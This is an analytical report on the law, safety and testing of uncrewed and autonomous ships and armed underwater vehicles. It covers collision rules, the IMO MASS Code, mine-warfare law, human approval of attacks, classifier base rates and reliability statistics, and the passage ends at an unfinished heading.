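A test that counts only collisions would not distinguish a correct manoeuvre from a wrong turn that happened to avoid one. In the crossing above, suppose one vessel turns 30 degrees to starboard immediately and passes the other ship at 1.1 miles. A second waits 10 minutes, turns 60 degrees and passes at 0.7 miles. A third turns 30 degrees to port and also passes at 1.1 miles. All three would meet a half-mile minimum. Under a better test, the second would also lose marks for acting late and the third for crossing ahead.

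*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) derives its scores from a version of the rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true over time. For example, it expresses the duty not to collide as:

G ¬collides(i, j)

G means "at all times", ¬ means "not", and i and j are the two vessels. The method calculates three scores for every other vessel nearby, covering give-way duties, stand-on duties and the severity of any collision. Severity is the highest relative speed at which the vessels collide. If neither vessel in the crossing acted, they would collide at a relative speed of 17 knots.

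In the encounter with a tanker and a cargo ship, the uncrewed vessel would have six scores. Separate scores let a reviewer see that the vessel broke its stand-on duty to the tanker to give way to the cargo ship, which a single total would hide. The scores still depend on how the designers turned words like "early" into numbers, so two laboratories could score the same manoeuvre differently.

Another approach grades the response instead of setting a sharp limit. The review of explainable decision support describes a system that uses distance, relative speed and manoeuvrability to recommend an "avoidance degree", such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust", with a level of confidence. A remote operator can understand this quickly. However, Rule 8 requires changes that are large enough for other vessels to notice, and a slight adjustment may be too small.

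### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 IMO adopted the MASS Code, its first safety code for ships that work remotely or autonomously. The code took effect on 1 July but is voluntary. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), governments will first gain experience with the voluntary code. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory one by July 2030, for entry into force in January 2032. The Maritime Executive reported that the code could become mandatory as early as 2028, but IMO plans only to develop the mandatory text that year.

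The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume) or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). Most uncrewed boats are far smaller, but IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller ships as far as practicable.

The final text, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, requires compliance with the COLREGs and adds goals for navigation software, which should continuously monitor the ship's surroundings, predict what will happen next and avoid collisions without creating other serious risks. Designers and national authorities decide which sensors and passing distances are needed to meet these goals.

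One master must be responsible for the ship at all times, though that person can be on shore if no one is aboard. The owner must define one or more fallback states for the ship to enter if it can no longer operate within its approved limits. The connection to shore should keep working after any single failure, and the ship should have measures in place in case the connection is lost completely, including a fallback state if necessary.

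Governments supported adoption but had reservations, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*. One restated its right to regulate the entry of these ships into its waters. Another thought there was too little experience to decide whether a control room on shore could count as part of a ship's bridge. Some argued that meeting the 2030 date should not take priority over the quality of the rules.

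Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, finds a contradiction in the draft code, which defines autonomous functions as ones that work without human intervention but also requires human oversight and control. The definition and the requirement can be compatible if a person supervises the software and steps in only when necessary, but this is much harder to arrange for a ship that is out of contact.

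### Whether cameras and software count as a look-out

Rule 5 requires a look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". People who think software is enough can point out that the rule doesn't mention a human and that "all available means" can include cameras. Their opponents reply that in 1972 sight and hearing meant a person's eyes and ears, and that the other means were to be used in addition to them.

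The MASS Code partly resolves this for cargo ships. It allows qualified people on shore to keep a safe watch, so they can see and hear through cameras and microphones. It also allows software to analyse the surroundings. But the code supplements the COLREGs and cannot override them, and nothing in its chapters on watchkeeping and navigation makes software alone a proper look-out.

The most defensible reading is that cameras and software can already form part of a look-out, but using software with no human watch is legally untested. An owner who planned to send an uncrewed cargo ship out of contact would struggle to show that it met the code's watchkeeping provisions. After a collision, a court would probably ask whether the equipment could detect what a competent crew would have seen and heard, so a vessel without microphones would be in a weak position however good its cameras were.

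### Claiming special status

The regulations give priority to a vessel "not under command", but only if some exceptional circumstance leaves it unable to manoeuvre as the rules require. A vessel that is out of contact does not qualify if its software can still steer and avoid traffic. A planned period without communication is not an exceptional circumstance either, because it is deliberate.

A vessel that depends entirely on remote steering might qualify as "not under command" if its link failed unexpectedly. It would then have to show two red lights, one above the other, at night or two black balls by day. The lights should switch on automatically, because an operator who has lost the link cannot turn them on. The case for that status is weaker if the vessel stops its engine as a fallback but could restart it.

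A second category, "restricted in her ability to manoeuvre", depends on the vessel's work. It includes vessels engaged in surveying, underwater operations or mine clearance if the work prevents them from keeping out of the way of other vessels. An uncrewed boat towing a long sonar cable might qualify because of the tow, as a crewed boat would, but not because it has no crew. The MASS Code likewise starts from the position that an autonomous ship "does not have any privilege over conventional ships".

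### Underwater vehicles at the surface

The regulations define a vessel as any water craft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". It is unclear whether this includes a small glider that carries only sensors. A large vehicle with a payload bay, such as Orca, fits the definition more easily when it surfaces. The give-way rules apply only to vessels in sight of one another, so they do not apply to either vehicle while it is submerged.

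The legal answer makes little practical difference to a glider, because a cargo ship's crew will probably never see it and it is too slow to get out of the way. Its operators therefore have to avoid ships by choosing water with little traffic and having the glider listen for engines before it surfaces. Listening may still miss a sailing boat, which makes little noise.

A larger vehicle should carry lights that ships can see. If its shape makes the standard light arrangement impossible, Rule 1 lets its government approve the closest possible arrangement. If launching or recovering the vehicle restricts a nearby support ship's movement, the ship can show the signals for underwater operations. These warn other ships to keep clear of the support ship, but they don't protect a vehicle that surfaces 2 miles away.

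### Naval vessels

Warships have to follow the COLREGs too. Governments may give them extra lights and signals, but the steering rules still apply. Seahawk therefore has the same duty to give way in a crossing as a container ship, even when the carrier group has switched off its radios.

The MASS Code excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service, so it does not apply to a navy's uncrewed boat on such service, whether or not the boat legally counts as a warship. Because the navy does not need a certificate under the code, it has to judge for itself whether the vessel's look-out is good enough and whether its software should run at sea without a person watching.

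## Armed vehicles that must decide alone

An armed vehicle that is out of contact may detect a possible target when no one can approve or cancel an attack. Navies accepted a similar situation long before they had computers when they used naval mines, which explode without anyone giving an order at the time. Mines are the oldest long-dwell weapons, which wait in the water for days to years and attack when their own sensors detect a match. Much of the argument about newer armed vehicles is about how much a commander can authorize in advance, as commanders do when laying mines.

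### From contact mines to Hammerhead

A contact mine explodes when a vessel strikes it. The crew that lays it chooses the place, depth and date, but either a ferry or a battleship can then set it off. Heavy use of such mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 led governments to agree a treaty in 1907 to protect merchant shipping, according to Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*.

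Influence mines explode when they sense a passing ship's sound, its magnetism or the change in water pressure it causes. A navy can therefore choose where to lay them and what type of ship they should target, but a mine may apply its settings weeks later to a ship the minelayers have never seen. The mine also cannot detect what a ship is doing, because a liner carrying troops sounds the same as one carrying refugees.

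CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", combined a mine with a torpedo. The US Navy tested the concept in the 1970s, according to Ocean News' *Medusa & Hammerhead to Modernize Underwater Mining*. CAPTOR waited in one place, listened, and released a torpedo at what it classed as a hostile submarine. A contact mine endangers only vessels that touch it, but if a torpedo can search up to 5 kilometres from its mooring, the weapon covers nearly 80 square kilometres. Whoever approves it has to consider everything that might pass through that area.

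The US Navy has retired CAPTOR and is buying a replacement called Hammerhead. Janes' *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine* describes a weapon for deeper water that uses an existing lightweight torpedo, the Mk 54. The Navy wants underwater vehicles to lay it. In April 2020, the command that buys the Navy's ships and weapons expected up to 30 prototypes, with usable ones by September 2023 (NAVSEA, 2020). Military Aerospace's *Navy expands production of GDMS Hammerhead undersea warfare system* reports that the Navy has since ordered 188 more units for $229.7 million, due by October 2028. It lists communications among the improvements over CAPTOR but does not mention whether a commander could use them to switch the weapon off.

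Public descriptions differ on what Hammerhead attacks. In the 2020 announcement its targets are "anti-submarine warfare assets", which would normally mean the ships and aircraft that hunt submarines, while in later accounts they are submarines. The announcement was probably poorly worded, but the same wording in an actual order would be a serious mistake, because the target type is one of the few things a commander can still control.

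| Weapon | What people decide beforehand | What the device determines later |
|---|---|---|
| Contact mine | Place, depth and date | Only whether something has struck it |
| Influence mine | Also which signatures set it off | Whether a passing ship matches |
| CAPTOR | Place, date, and submarines as the only target | Whether a sound comes from a submarine, and when to release the torpedo, which then finds the target |
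| Hammerhead | Much the same, though an uncrewed vehicle may do the laying | Much the same, with newer sensors and more processing |
| Armed vehicle on patrol | Area, time limit, target types and forbidden actions | Also where to search, and which of several possible targets to attack |

### The strike at Novorossiysk

On 15 December 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that an underwater vehicle called Sub Sea Baby had struck a Russian submarine moored in the naval base at Novorossiysk. Naval News' *Ukraine strikes Russian submarine with ‘Sub Sea Baby’ drone* describes the SBU's video, which shows a large explosion at the submarine's stern. If the account is right, this was probably the first time anyone used an armed underwater vehicle of this kind in combat.

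Russia's defence ministry denied that the attack had harmed any ship, submarine or crew. But its statement, reported by Novaya Gazeta Europe, blamed the attempt on "an underwater unmanned vehicle", so the two governments agree on the type of weapon. The SBU confirmed its claim to TWZ, which could not verify it independently (*Ukraine Claims World’s First Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine*, 2025). The submarine analyst H.I. Sutton considered it "almost certain" that the submarine was out of service, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *In First Attack By UUV, Ukraine’s ‘Sub Sea Baby’ Drone*. He was judging mainly from the video, in which smoke hides the aftermath.

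How the vehicle found the submarine is unknown. Naval News thinks the vehicle probably followed waypoints into the harbour and then steered itself to the target, but does not rule out live guidance. The video appears to come from a harbour camera, so Ukraine may have been watching the base through Russian equipment. It is unclear whether anyone used the camera's footage to direct the vehicle.

Who chose the target depends on how the vehicle was guided. If Ukrainian officers picked out one submarine on camera and programmed the position of its berth, they chose the target and the vehicle only had to reach it. If they sent the vehicle to search the harbour, its software chose from the vessels it found. If they steered it to the end, they chose the target and could have called off the attack. A warship tied up inside an enemy naval base is one of the easiest targets to approve in advance, so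 even a fully autonomous strike there would be weak evidence that a vehicle could choose correctly in open water.

### Poseidon

The ability to recall a weapon matters most for Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian underwater vehicle designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Vladimir Putin announced the project in 2018 and said in October 2025 that Russia had tested the vehicle. Published estimates of its speed vary widely, but at 50 knots it would take 3.6 days to travel 8,000 kilometres. No one can recall a ballistic missile after launch either, but it arrives in about half an hour. During Poseidon's longer journey, governments could agree to stop a war or discover that a warning of attack was false.

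A recall order might not reach Russia's Poseidon, because a vehicle running deep in mid-ocean would have to come up or pass near a relay to receive one. Its designers could make it disable itself unless it received a fresh order partway, but an enemy could then stop it by destroying the headquarters that sends the order. That would undermine the purpose Russia gives for Poseidon, which is to retaliate despite American missile defences. If it continued by default, it could still retaliate, but no one could stop it after a mistaken launch. Public accounts don't establish which rule it follows.

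The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons doesn't help, because it binds only the states that joined it, and Russia has not. The *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, a guide from the US Naval War College, reaches the same conclusion. James Kraska, one of its authors, summarises the second edition in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025).

### What the 1907 convention requires

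The treaty that followed the Russo-Japanese War, Hague Convention VIII, still provides the basic rules for naval mines. In the text published by the U.S. State Department, Article I forbids three things:

- Unanchored contact mines, unless their design makes them safe "one hour at most" after the minelayer loses control of them.
- Anchored contact mines that remain dangerous after breaking loose.
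- Torpedoes that remain dangerous after missing their target.

Chatham House, a research institute in London, describes the one-hour limit as running from the time of laying. For a drifting mine, it makes little difference whether the hour starts at laying or at loss of control, since the crew normally loses control as soon as it releases the mine. If the hour starts at loss of control, an armed vehicle with a working link could remain under control for days before the hour began.

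The convention sets no specific deadline for anchored mines, but governments must do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time". If they stop watching the mines, they must warn shipowners about the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. After the war, each government must do its utmost to remove the mines it laid.

The convention covers only contact mines and applies only if every country in the war has joined it. Haines (2014), in *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, found that the convention had never strictly applied in any war since 1907. Its drafters gave it an initial term of seven years and planned to reconsider the subject, possibly at a third peace conference, which never met. Haines still concludes that the convention has influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through accepted practice rather than a treaty. Nasu and Letts add that its basic restrictions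 now apply to all naval mines.

The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), written by a group of experts, restates the customary rules. It is influential but not binding. It applies the one-hour rule to free-floating mines of any type and requires them to be directed against a military objective. Under the manual, navies must record where they lay mines. They must also announce armed mines, unless the mines can explode only against vessels that are lawful military targets.

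Under paragraph 81, mines must also become harmless if they come loose or if "control over them is otherwise lost". How this applies to a vehicle that is out of contact depends on what "control" means. It plausibly means that the weapon is where its owner intended and will behave as set. It is unlikely to mean that the owner can send the weapon orders, because the rule would then forbid most mines ever laid. On this reading, a submerged vehicle keeping a planned silence could still be under control, unless it had drifted out of its area.

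### Warship, torpedo or mine

An armed vehicle doesn't fit neatly into any of the existing legal categories, and the choice affects how long it can work without contact.

| Category | What follows | Problem for a vehicle out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Warship | It may attack enemy forces in its own right and pass through foreign waters | The usual definition requires a commanding officer and a crew |
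| Torpedo | It must become harmless at the end of its run | A vehicle that searches for ten days has no obvious end to its run |
| Free-floating mine | It must become harmless within an hour of the loss of control | A long silent mission may be unlawful, depending on what "control" means |

Nasu and Letts do not settle on one classification for these vehicles. They think states will probably treat a single-use vehicle as a torpedo, but that category fits a reusable vehicle less well. They also note that torpedoes and mines, unlike warships, have no right of passage through another country's territorial sea, so a government that calls its vehicle a weapon gives up that right for it.

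Legal experts disagree about whether uncrewed craft can be warships. In *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, Schmitt and Goddard (2017) thought they were unlikely to qualify. When experts met to update the San Remo Manual, many opposed including certain uncrewed craft, according to the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*. The second edition of the Newport Manual is more accommodating and allows an autonomous vessel's officer and crew to serve on another ship or ashore, according to Kraska's summary. But it classes as weapons the expendable, remotely controlled explosive craft that Russia and Ukraine have used. Sub Sea Baby would probably count as a weapon too, whether or not anyone was steering it.

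The rules about targets apply whichever category a government chooses, and its own policy may add conditions. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs human judgement over autonomous weapons, does not apply to mines. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, so a planner should check the current text.

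### Approving attacks in advance

People who consider advance approval sufficient can cite more than a century of mine warfare. A commander who lays a minefield decides in advance where it will be, how long it will stay and what it may attack. The San Remo Manual places the duty of care on those who "plan, decide upon or execute an attack". The commander can exercise much of that care beforehand by studying the traffic, choosing a quiet area, warning shipping and setting a short time limit.

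This argument is stronger underwater, because very few civilians travel in submerged vessels. A weapon that attacks only submarines, in a declared area for two weeks, may endanger fewer civilians than a missile that a person fires at a distant radar contact. Requiring a person to approve each attack would rule out such selective mines along with cruder ones.

Limits of place and time are fairly easy to write into a vehicle's orders, but a target type is harder to define in a way that matches the law. A merchant ship may become a lawful target if it carries troops, lays mines or refuses an order to stop, and its engine noise would reveal none of this. Nasu and Letts question how an uncrewed craft could establish these facts, or board a ship to search it. A warship may not be attacked once it has surrendered. The case for approving attacks in advance is therefore much stronger for submarines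 in a closed area than for anything on the surface, and a careful commander would exclude merchant ships altogether.

### Requiring a person for each attack

Others think a person must judge each attack because the facts that make it lawful can change at the last moment. Under the San Remo Manual, a commander must cancel or suspend an attack as soon as it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Someone has to be watching to notice this. That person might also notice something the orders didn't anticipate, such as a rescue boat alongside a surfaced submarine.

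According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The article reports that the UN human rights office has raised concerns about accountability and about whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross worries that people cannot predict or limit such a weapon's effects well enough to protect civilians.

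This requirement would rule out most attacks by a submerged vehicle. If the vehicle detects a ship moving at 10 knots and has to wait 12 hours for its next check-in, the ship could be 222 kilometres away by the time anyone replies. The vehicle could still report what it found, or attack with permission while it was near a gateway. Supporters of the requirement would accept this limit, but a navy might not if its enemy had no such rule.

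Human approval can also become a formality if the vehicle can send only a short report of what it detected, because the person receiving it cannot check the sonar data and may just agree. To judge the report properly, that person needs independent information, such as a list of friendly submarines in the area or a recent aircraft sighting.

### A ban or a treaty

The main argument for a treaty is that navies acting alone have little reason to restrain themselves. A navy that keeps a person in charge of every attack may lose to one that does not, but a treaty would bind both. Armed groups could also obtain autonomous weapons if governments build and sell them freely. The 1907 convention is a useful precedent. The governments that signed it stated in the preamble that they could not yet forbid contact mines, and they agreed to restrict them instead.

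The ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A weapon like CAPTOR targets vessels, although it would kill their crews, so it would probably be restricted rather than banned. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. That could include a submerged vehicle with no communications link, unless limits set before launch count as meaningful control.

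Governments discussed such rules in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Midway through, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach and that the convention requires consensus. The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

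Naval weapons could still be left out. The convention's existing protocol on mines excludes anti-ship mines at sea, and a Swedish proposal to add a protocol for them found little support. Countries also have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, so a government could argue that an advanced mine does not count as one. Inspectors would have trouble checking compliance, because a vehicle that waits for permission to attack may differ only in its software from one that does not.

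### Why a 99 per cent classifier can usually be wrong

Suppose a vehicle's software correctly flags 99% of hostile vessels and wrongly flags 1% of all others. If 100,000 vessels pass and one in a thousand is hostile, it flags 99 of the 100 hostile ones. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 others. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are correct, or about 9%. In general:

share of alarms that are correct = dh / (dh + f(1 − h))

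Here h is the share of passing vessels that are hostile, d is the share of hostile vessels the software flags, and f is the share of non-hostile vessels it wrongly flags. In the table below, the software stays the same and only the traffic changes.

| Hostile vessels among those passing | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
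| None | 0% |

This supports advance approval in some places and undermines it in others. In a closed area where one vessel in ten is hostile, most alarms are correct. In a busy strait, the same weapon would mostly attack the wrong ships. For 90% of its alarms to be correct when one vessel in a thousand is hostile, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 9,000 non-hostile vessels. When a commander decides whether to approve a weapon, the share of hostile vessels in the traffic matters more than the weapon's accuracy in tests.

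A person who reviewed each alarm could prevent many of the 999 wrong attacks, but only with information the software did not have. A reviewer who sees only "hostile, 99 per cent" may approve nearly all of them. These figures are a reason for a treaty to limit where and for how long such weapons operate, since a minimum accuracy requirement alone would not protect ships in crowded water.

Real mistakes are also less random than those in this example. If a ferry sounds like the target, the software may flag it every time it passes. Its passengers would then face a much higher risk than the 1% average.

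### When circumstances change

After a ceasefire, the last row of the table applies. No lawful targets remain, so every attack is wrong, even if the software correctly identifies an enemy submarine. A vehicle that checks in every 24 hours may keep searching for targets for up to a day after the fighting ends, or longer if a check-in fails. An older mine with no receiver can't be notified at all. Smaller changes cause similar problems, such as a neutral navy entering the area or the commander's own side capturing an enemy ship.

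Negotiators can allow for this by making a ceasefire take effect later at sea than on land, so that every vehicle has time to make contact. They can also exchange the positions of mines and warn shipping away from the danger zones. Both measures depend on the navy knowing where its weapons are.

An expiry timer works without any contact. It also limits the number of chances to make a mistake. If f is the chance of wrongly flagging a vessel that is not hostile, n the number of such vessels that pass each day, and t the number of days the weapon stays armed, then:

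chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿᵗ

With five such vessels a day and a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after one day, 39% after ten and 78% after 30, if the errors are independent. A short timer is therefore useful even if the war continues. But the navy then has to return and replace the weapons, perhaps under fire, and it may be tempted to set the timer for the longest war it can imagine.

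Timers sometimes fail. If each of 188 weapons had a 1% chance of staying armed after its expiry date, there would be an 85% chance that at least one did. No one could tell from a distance which ones were still armed, so clearance crews would have to treat them all as live. The designer has to decide whether an expired weapon should disarm or destroy itself. A disarmed weapon still contains explosives that someone may find. One that destroys itself has to be somewhere safe at the time, and the Ukrainian boat that blew up in the port of Constanța was not.

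A recall signal can end an attack earlier than a timer could. Operators can already arm and disarm some bottom mines remotely, according to Chatham House. Under water, someone may have to bring a transmitter within a few kilometres of each weapon. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success and crews make three independent attempts per weapon, they should expect one or two weapons out of 188 to remain armed. The weapon must also reject false recall messages, or an opponent could disarm it.

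The alternative is to require regular permission to stay armed. The commander sends a renewal at each check-in, and the vehicle disarms if the renewals stop. Lost messages then make the weapon harmless instead of leaving it dangerous. A vehicle that checks in every 12 hours, receives nine renewals in ten, and disarms after three misses in a row has about a 5% chance of disarming by mistake over 30 days. After a ceasefire, the commander stops sending renewals, and the vehicle disarms within 36 hours even if it never receives a recall order.

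Naval commanders may object that an enemy could disarm the whole force by jamming its check-ins, and that surfacing twice a day would reveal where the vehicles are. They could lengthen the interval between check-ins, but the vehicles would then take longer to disarm after a ceasefire. A weapon moored in deep water cannot surface at all, so it would need a gateway nearby or have to rely on its timer.

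The commander still has duties after a vehicle is disarmed. Under the San Remo Manual, each side must do its utmost to remove its mines or make them harmless after the fighting stops. A clearance team can normally find a moored mine from the record of where it was laid. A vehicle that has patrolled for weeks could be anywhere in its area, so the commander should order it to go to a recorded place before its battery runs out.

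## Testing and approving a vessel before it goes out of contact

The officer who approves a mission cannot help the vessel once it is out of contact, so before launch she needs evidence that the machinery will last, that the software will carry out the mission as ordered, and that each fallback action works when triggered. The operators must also be able to predict what the vessel will do, so they can decide where to look for it if it misses a check-in.

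Testing whether operators can predict a vessel's behavior is cheap but easy to overlook. Camargos Pereira reports that Captain James L. Clark, who commands a US naval special warfare task force, told a conference in May 2026 that the military must build trust between operators and their underwater systems. Testers can check whether that trust is justified by describing a situation, such as a missed contact with the battery at 40%, and having operators write down what the vessel will do before the test is run. The sample has to be fairly large, because operators who get 18 of 20 situations right could still, at 95% confidence, be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

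### From simulation to a deliberate loss of contact

Simulation usually comes first because it is cheap. Testers can run the ten-day survey thousands of times with different currents and missed contacts to find orders that send the vehicle home too late. They can also stage hundreds of near-collisions without risk. But a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. The vehicles off La Spezia, for instance, lost far more packets at sea than in simulation. If a simulation overestimates how reliable the link is, it will also overestimate how reliable every fallback action that uses the link is.

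In the next stage, testers inject faults into the real computers and machinery in a workshop or tank. They can freeze the main computer, hold the depth reading at 50 metres while the pressure rises, set the clock an hour wrong, or let the vehicle receive but not transmit. Twenty such faults make 190 pairs, which testers could try in about 63 hours at 20 minutes per pair. These tests can expose a drop weight that jams or a miswired timer, but they cannot reproduce three weeks of corrosion and marine growth.

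In escorted trials, the vessel meets real waves, traffic and sensor noise while a crew aboard or in a chase boat stands ready to take over. The crew can distort the results by asking other ships over the radio to keep clear, which the vessel could not do alone, or by taking control a few seconds before the software would have acted. Testers should count every intervention as a failure unless the recorded data show that the vessel would have recovered without it.

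The final trials are unescorted, and testers deliberately cut the link. They should use a closed area, keep a separate emergency stop, and not tell the operators when the cut will come, so that the trial also tests the people on shore. The cut must last longer than the vessel's waiting period, or the fallback action won't start. Testers should also restore the link partway through a fallback to see whether the vessel carries out an old queued order. The Starlink outage of August 2025 was in effect an unplanned test, in which two dozen US Navy boats lost their link and drifted.

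Even this last stage covers too few hours to reveal rare failures, which are often mundane. Griffiths, Millard and colleagues (2001), in *On the Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, analysed the recorded faults of a British survey vehicle and found that few involved its autonomy. Most were typical of complex electrical and mechanical equipment at sea. A test programme that concentrates on software may therefore miss hardware faults, such as a bad connector, that can end a mission.

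### What a clean record proves

Suppose a vessel completes n independent trials without a failure. The highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Even if all 101 scenarios in Sea Hunter's early tests were independent successes, the software could still have a failure rate of 2.9%, or about one encounter in 34. At that rate, a vessel that met 50 ships on a voyage would have a 77% chance of at least one failure.

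Machinery runs continuously, so engineers use the mean time between failures, M. If failures are equally likely at any moment, the chance of running for t hours without one is:

chance of no failure = e^(−t/M)

A 30-day mission lasts 720 hours. For a 90% chance of completing it without a critical failure, the vessel's mean time between critical failures (M) has to be about 6,800 hours. To show this at 95% confidence, the vessel would have to run for about three times as long, 20,500 hours, without a critical failure. This would take one vessel two years and four months, or ten vessels 85 days. As a rule of thumb, for these levels of reliability and confidence, the test time without a critical failure has to be about 28 times the length of the mission.

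A vessel whose true mean time between failures was exactly 6,800 hours would pass this test only 5% of the time. A vessel would have to be more than four times as reliable as the mission requires to have an even chance of passing. An approving officer can accept less than 95% confidence but should choose the level before seeing the results.

### The T38's eight days

In 2026 a US Navy test range sent a T38 Devil Ray, a 38-foot boat, about 400 nautical miles off California for 192 hours. Its maker, MARTAC (2026), called the mission "completely autonomous" and claimed a new level of reliability for boats of its class. Navy Leaders' *MARTAC Hails Success Of Eight-Day Devil Ray USV Mission* (2026) reports the company's statement that the boat needed no intervention or escort.

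These accounts do not define a failure or list minor faults. Spencer Holloway, who directs the range's Future Capabilities Office, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Mission Shows Promise of Autonomous Boats for Pacific Ops* that speed, heading and engine temperatures remained stable. The boat also spent two days running on one engine at a time to save fuel. Operators kept both engines available, and MARTAC says this was "not a failure scenario", so the period does not show how the boat would respond to a broken engine.

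If nothing critical failed, the 192 hours support a mean time between failures of at least 64 hours, at 95% confidence. The true figure is probably much higher, but this mission alone is not enough evidence for that. By the rule of thumb above, a mean of 64 hours gives a 90% chance of success on a mission of just under seven hours.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other records, on the generous assumption that nothing critical failed.

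| Record | Hours | Mean time between failures it supports | Chance of completing 30 days at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying run for the US Navy's order of September 2026 | 26 | 9 hours | Almost none |
| T38 mission | 192 | 64 hours | Almost none |
| Envoy's submerged voyage | 385 | 129 hours | 0.4% |
| Metron's software with little or no communication | 1,000 | 334 hours | 12% |
| What a 30-day mission would need | 20,500 | 6,800 hours | 90% |

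A longer voyage shows why the definition of failure matters. NIWC Atlantic's *Technically Speaking Podcast* (2026) describes an uncrewed surface vessel that crossed the Atlantic in 62 days, despite storms and an equipment failure. The crossing supports about 500 hours between failures if the equipment failure is excluded because the vessel still arrived, but about 310 hours if it counts as a critical failure.

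During the T38 mission, the boat met real traffic and waves of up to 10 feet, far from help. Holloway argued that short, scripted demonstrations are not enough to understand autonomy, and he was right to want a test like this. But he also described the boat as under "remote supervisory control", and Camargos Pereira lists its links as line-of-sight radio, mobile networks, satellite communications and Starlink. Published accounts mention communications constraints but no deliberate loss of contact. The mission is therefore evidence of the boat's endurance under supervision, but little evidence of how it would behave out of contact.

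The Navy acquired five T38s in fiscal 2025. Together they would need 107 clean runs of this length, or about 21 each, to reach 20,500 hours.

### How often gliders fail

Underwater gliders have the best published records, because laboratories have run them for months at a time since the early 2000s. *Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design* (Brito, Smeed and Griffiths, 2014) covers 205 missions by 56 commercial gliders from 12 European laboratories. Technical problems ended 63 missions early, and ten gliders were lost, five of them in Arctic or Antarctic waters, where a ship could rarely reach them.

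Many of these missions were short by design, so the researchers could not simply count how many lasted 90 days. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies together the share of missions that survive each interval:

S = Π (nᵢ − dᵢ) / nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of missions still running at the start of interval i, and dᵢ is the number that fail during it. If 40 gliders are still at sea on day 20 and one fails, the estimate falls by a fortieth. A glider that returned as planned on day 15 counts as a success until then and is excluded from later intervals.

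Brito and colleagues estimated that gliders built to dive deep had about a 50% chance of completing 90 days without an early end, and a 27% chance of ending a 25-day mission early. Shallow gliders had a 59% chance of completing 30 days. Losing the vehicle was much rarer. A deep glider had a 97% chance of surviving 30 days and a shallow one had a 90% chance, though both estimates are imprecise. Dividing the deep gliders' total time at sea by their 47 aborts gives about 2,450 hours between failures, far below the 6,800 hours in the example.

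Rudnick, Davis and Sherman (2016), three American developers of the Spray glider, thought this assessment too pessimistic. *Spray Underwater Glider Operations* reports the glider's record over 297 missions and 28,091 days. Spray had an 83% chance of completing 100 days without a critical problem, and a 95% chance if only the loss of the glider or of control over its buoyancy is counted. It had 49 critical problems, an average of one every 13,800 hours or so, which would be reliable enough for the 30-day mission.

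Part of the difference is real, since the developers know their glider well and repair it themselves between missions. Differences in definitions also contribute. Rudnick and colleagues left sensor faults and marine growth out of their critical problems and excluded missions shorter than five days. Most of those short missions were planned tests, but 28 were early failures. Counting those failures reduces the figure to about 8,800 hours. However, some of their critical problems did not end the mission. One glider lost its tail fin, probably to fishing gear, but kept collecting data as a drifting float during a 375-day mission.

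Whether to count early failures depends on the mission. If the vessel spends its first five days near a recovery boat, it is reasonable to leave them out. If it goes out of contact within the first hour, the officer needs the figure that includes early failures.

For a navy that buys a vehicle off the shelf, the reliability figures for buyers are probably a better guide than those for developers. The causes of failure also suggest what to inspect. Leaks were the most common cause in the European data, and 14 of the 15 leaks were in Slocum gliders. Brito and colleagues suggest that users open Slocums more often than Seagliders and disturb the seals. Seagliders had more trouble with power and batteries, possibly because they all used lithium cells. Furgolle likewise considers lithium-ion batteries not quite reliable enough for military use.

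### Estimating the risk to Autosub3

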